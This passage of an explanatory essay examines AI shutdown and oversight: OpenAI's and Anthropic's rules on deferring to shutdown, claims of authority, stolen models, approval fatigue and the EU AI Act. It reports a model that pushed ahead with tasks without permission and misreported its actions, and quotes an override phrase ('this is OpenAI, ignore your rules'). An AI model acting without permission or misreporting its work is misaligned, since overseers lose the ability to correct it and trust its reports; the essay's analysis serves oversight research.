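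The rule states that the model's judgement may be wrong even when the model is confident. This addresses the weakness of the off-switch game, in which a very confident agent gains almost nothing by deferring. A rule can work even when the agent has no doubts, but its effectiveness depends on how well training has instilled it. OpenAI states in the same document that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The previous version, from August, already instructed models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but had no separate rule on cooperating with oversight.

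Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), published in January. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in its model Claude rather than give it strict rules. OpenAI favours a chain of command, arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey, it would have to settle moral questions for everyone. The two documents have similar positions on shutdown, though. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

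A model under either document still has to work out whether a message comes from someone with authority. In OpenAI's system, authority depends mainly on where a message sits in the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the Spec is the only source of top-level instructions. A user who types "this is OpenAI, ignore your rules" therefore gains no extra authority, even if the claim is true. This is a stronger defence than asking the model to spot impostors, but it works only if the model keeps track of which channel each message came through.

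Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful. The threshold for doubtful stop orders supports this approach, because a false request for caution usually does little harm, except in tasks like the database move, where stopping itself does damage. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz still lists claims of authority and prompt injection among the open questions about the constitution.

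### When the wrong people are in control

If criminals steal a copy of a model, or a rogue employee starts training it without permission, people with no right to give it orders can do so through the normal channel and in the normal form. Ordinary authentication may not detect this.

The constitution says that Claude should withdraw its help and aim to become safely passive if it has strong evidence that its oversight has been compromised. Even then, it shouldn't deceive anyone or resist being shut down. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Spec asks the model to flag such evidence. Flagging is useful if a legitimate person can still receive the warning, as when one employee misuses the system. It is less useful if thieves control the whole system, since the warning would go to them.

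Becoming passive resembles a drone's lost-link procedure because designers choose both fallbacks beforehand. But a drone responds to something simple it can measure, such as ten seconds without a signal. A model whose developer has lost control of it still receives clear signals and has to infer from other evidence that the wrong people are sending them.

An adversary can fake that evidence. A document that convinced an agent that criminals had taken over its developer could make it stop working for its real owner, much as a Ukrainian unit kept drones circling by triggering their fallback. The harm should be modest, because a passive agent only refuses to work and its owner can still shut it down or restart it. An agent that fought the supposed thieves would be far more dangerous to deceive. This is a good reason to keep the fallback passive, even though a passive model won't do much to resist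 a real theft.

A determined thief who has the model's files can retrain it until it cooperates. At best, the rule makes a stolen model less useful for a while, so keeping the files secure matters more.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Many products make the agent ask before it takes an important step, but this protects the user only if the agent does ask. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't always ask. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the model would push ahead with tasks without the user's permission. It also wasn't always honest about what it had done, which would make it harder for the user to correct it afterwards.

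A user who always says yes provides little supervision, even if the model always asks for permission. If the human in the off-switch game approves everything, waiting for approval is worth exactly as much as acting at once, which is −5 in the file-deletion example. The record would show that a person authorised the deletion, though that person contributed nothing to the decision.

Asking a person for approval more often can reduce protection. In a hypothetical case, an office worker's agent makes 50 requests a day and one in every 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful one arrives about every 20 days. After weeks of harmless requests, the worker reads only a tenth of them properly and so catches 10 per cent of the harmful ones.

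Now suppose that software passes on only the five riskiest requests a day and lets the agent go ahead with the rest. The software misses a fifth of the harmful requests, which go through with no human check. With so few requests to review, the worker reads 80 per cent of them and so catches 64 per cent of all harmful requests (0.8 × 0.8), over six times as many as before. The improvement depends on the worker paying more attention and on the software recognising most of the harmful requests, which an adversary will try to make look routine.

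Pilots grew to distrust terrain warnings after false ones, and frequent requests from AI agents could have a similar effect on users, but the pilots' experience doesn't measure that effect. A high approval rate wouldn't measure it either, because most requests may deserve approval. Researchers could measure it by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones, counting how many users reject them, and repeating the test after a month of daily use. Yue's agent worked well on a small inbox for weeks before it failed on the larger one, so a test that lasts an afternoon would probably overestimate how carefully people read requests.

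The content of the request also matters. "Delete 212 emails, including 40 from this week" gives the user more reason to stop and think than "Continue with inbox clean-up?"

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes both oversight and security legal duties, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also addresses approvals given without reading, by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

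Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. A forged stop order would reasonably count as such an attempt. The Act doesn't specify how strict the check on a stop order should be, so a developer has to balance Article 15's security requirement against Article 14's requirement for a stop that works. The calculation with C and L is one way to do that, and its result varies by product.

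These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, lists Articles 14 and 15 among the provisions affected. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2 December 2027*.

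The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in the products listed in Annex I, such as lifts, machinery and medical devices, which already have their own EU safety rules (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*).

Many AI agents will fall outside the high-risk rules even then. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An AI agent that helps keep the power company's grid safe would probably be high-risk, but one that only reads contractors' emails and books repairs probably wouldn't be. Nor would an assistant that sorts a personal inbox, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for Yue's assistant.
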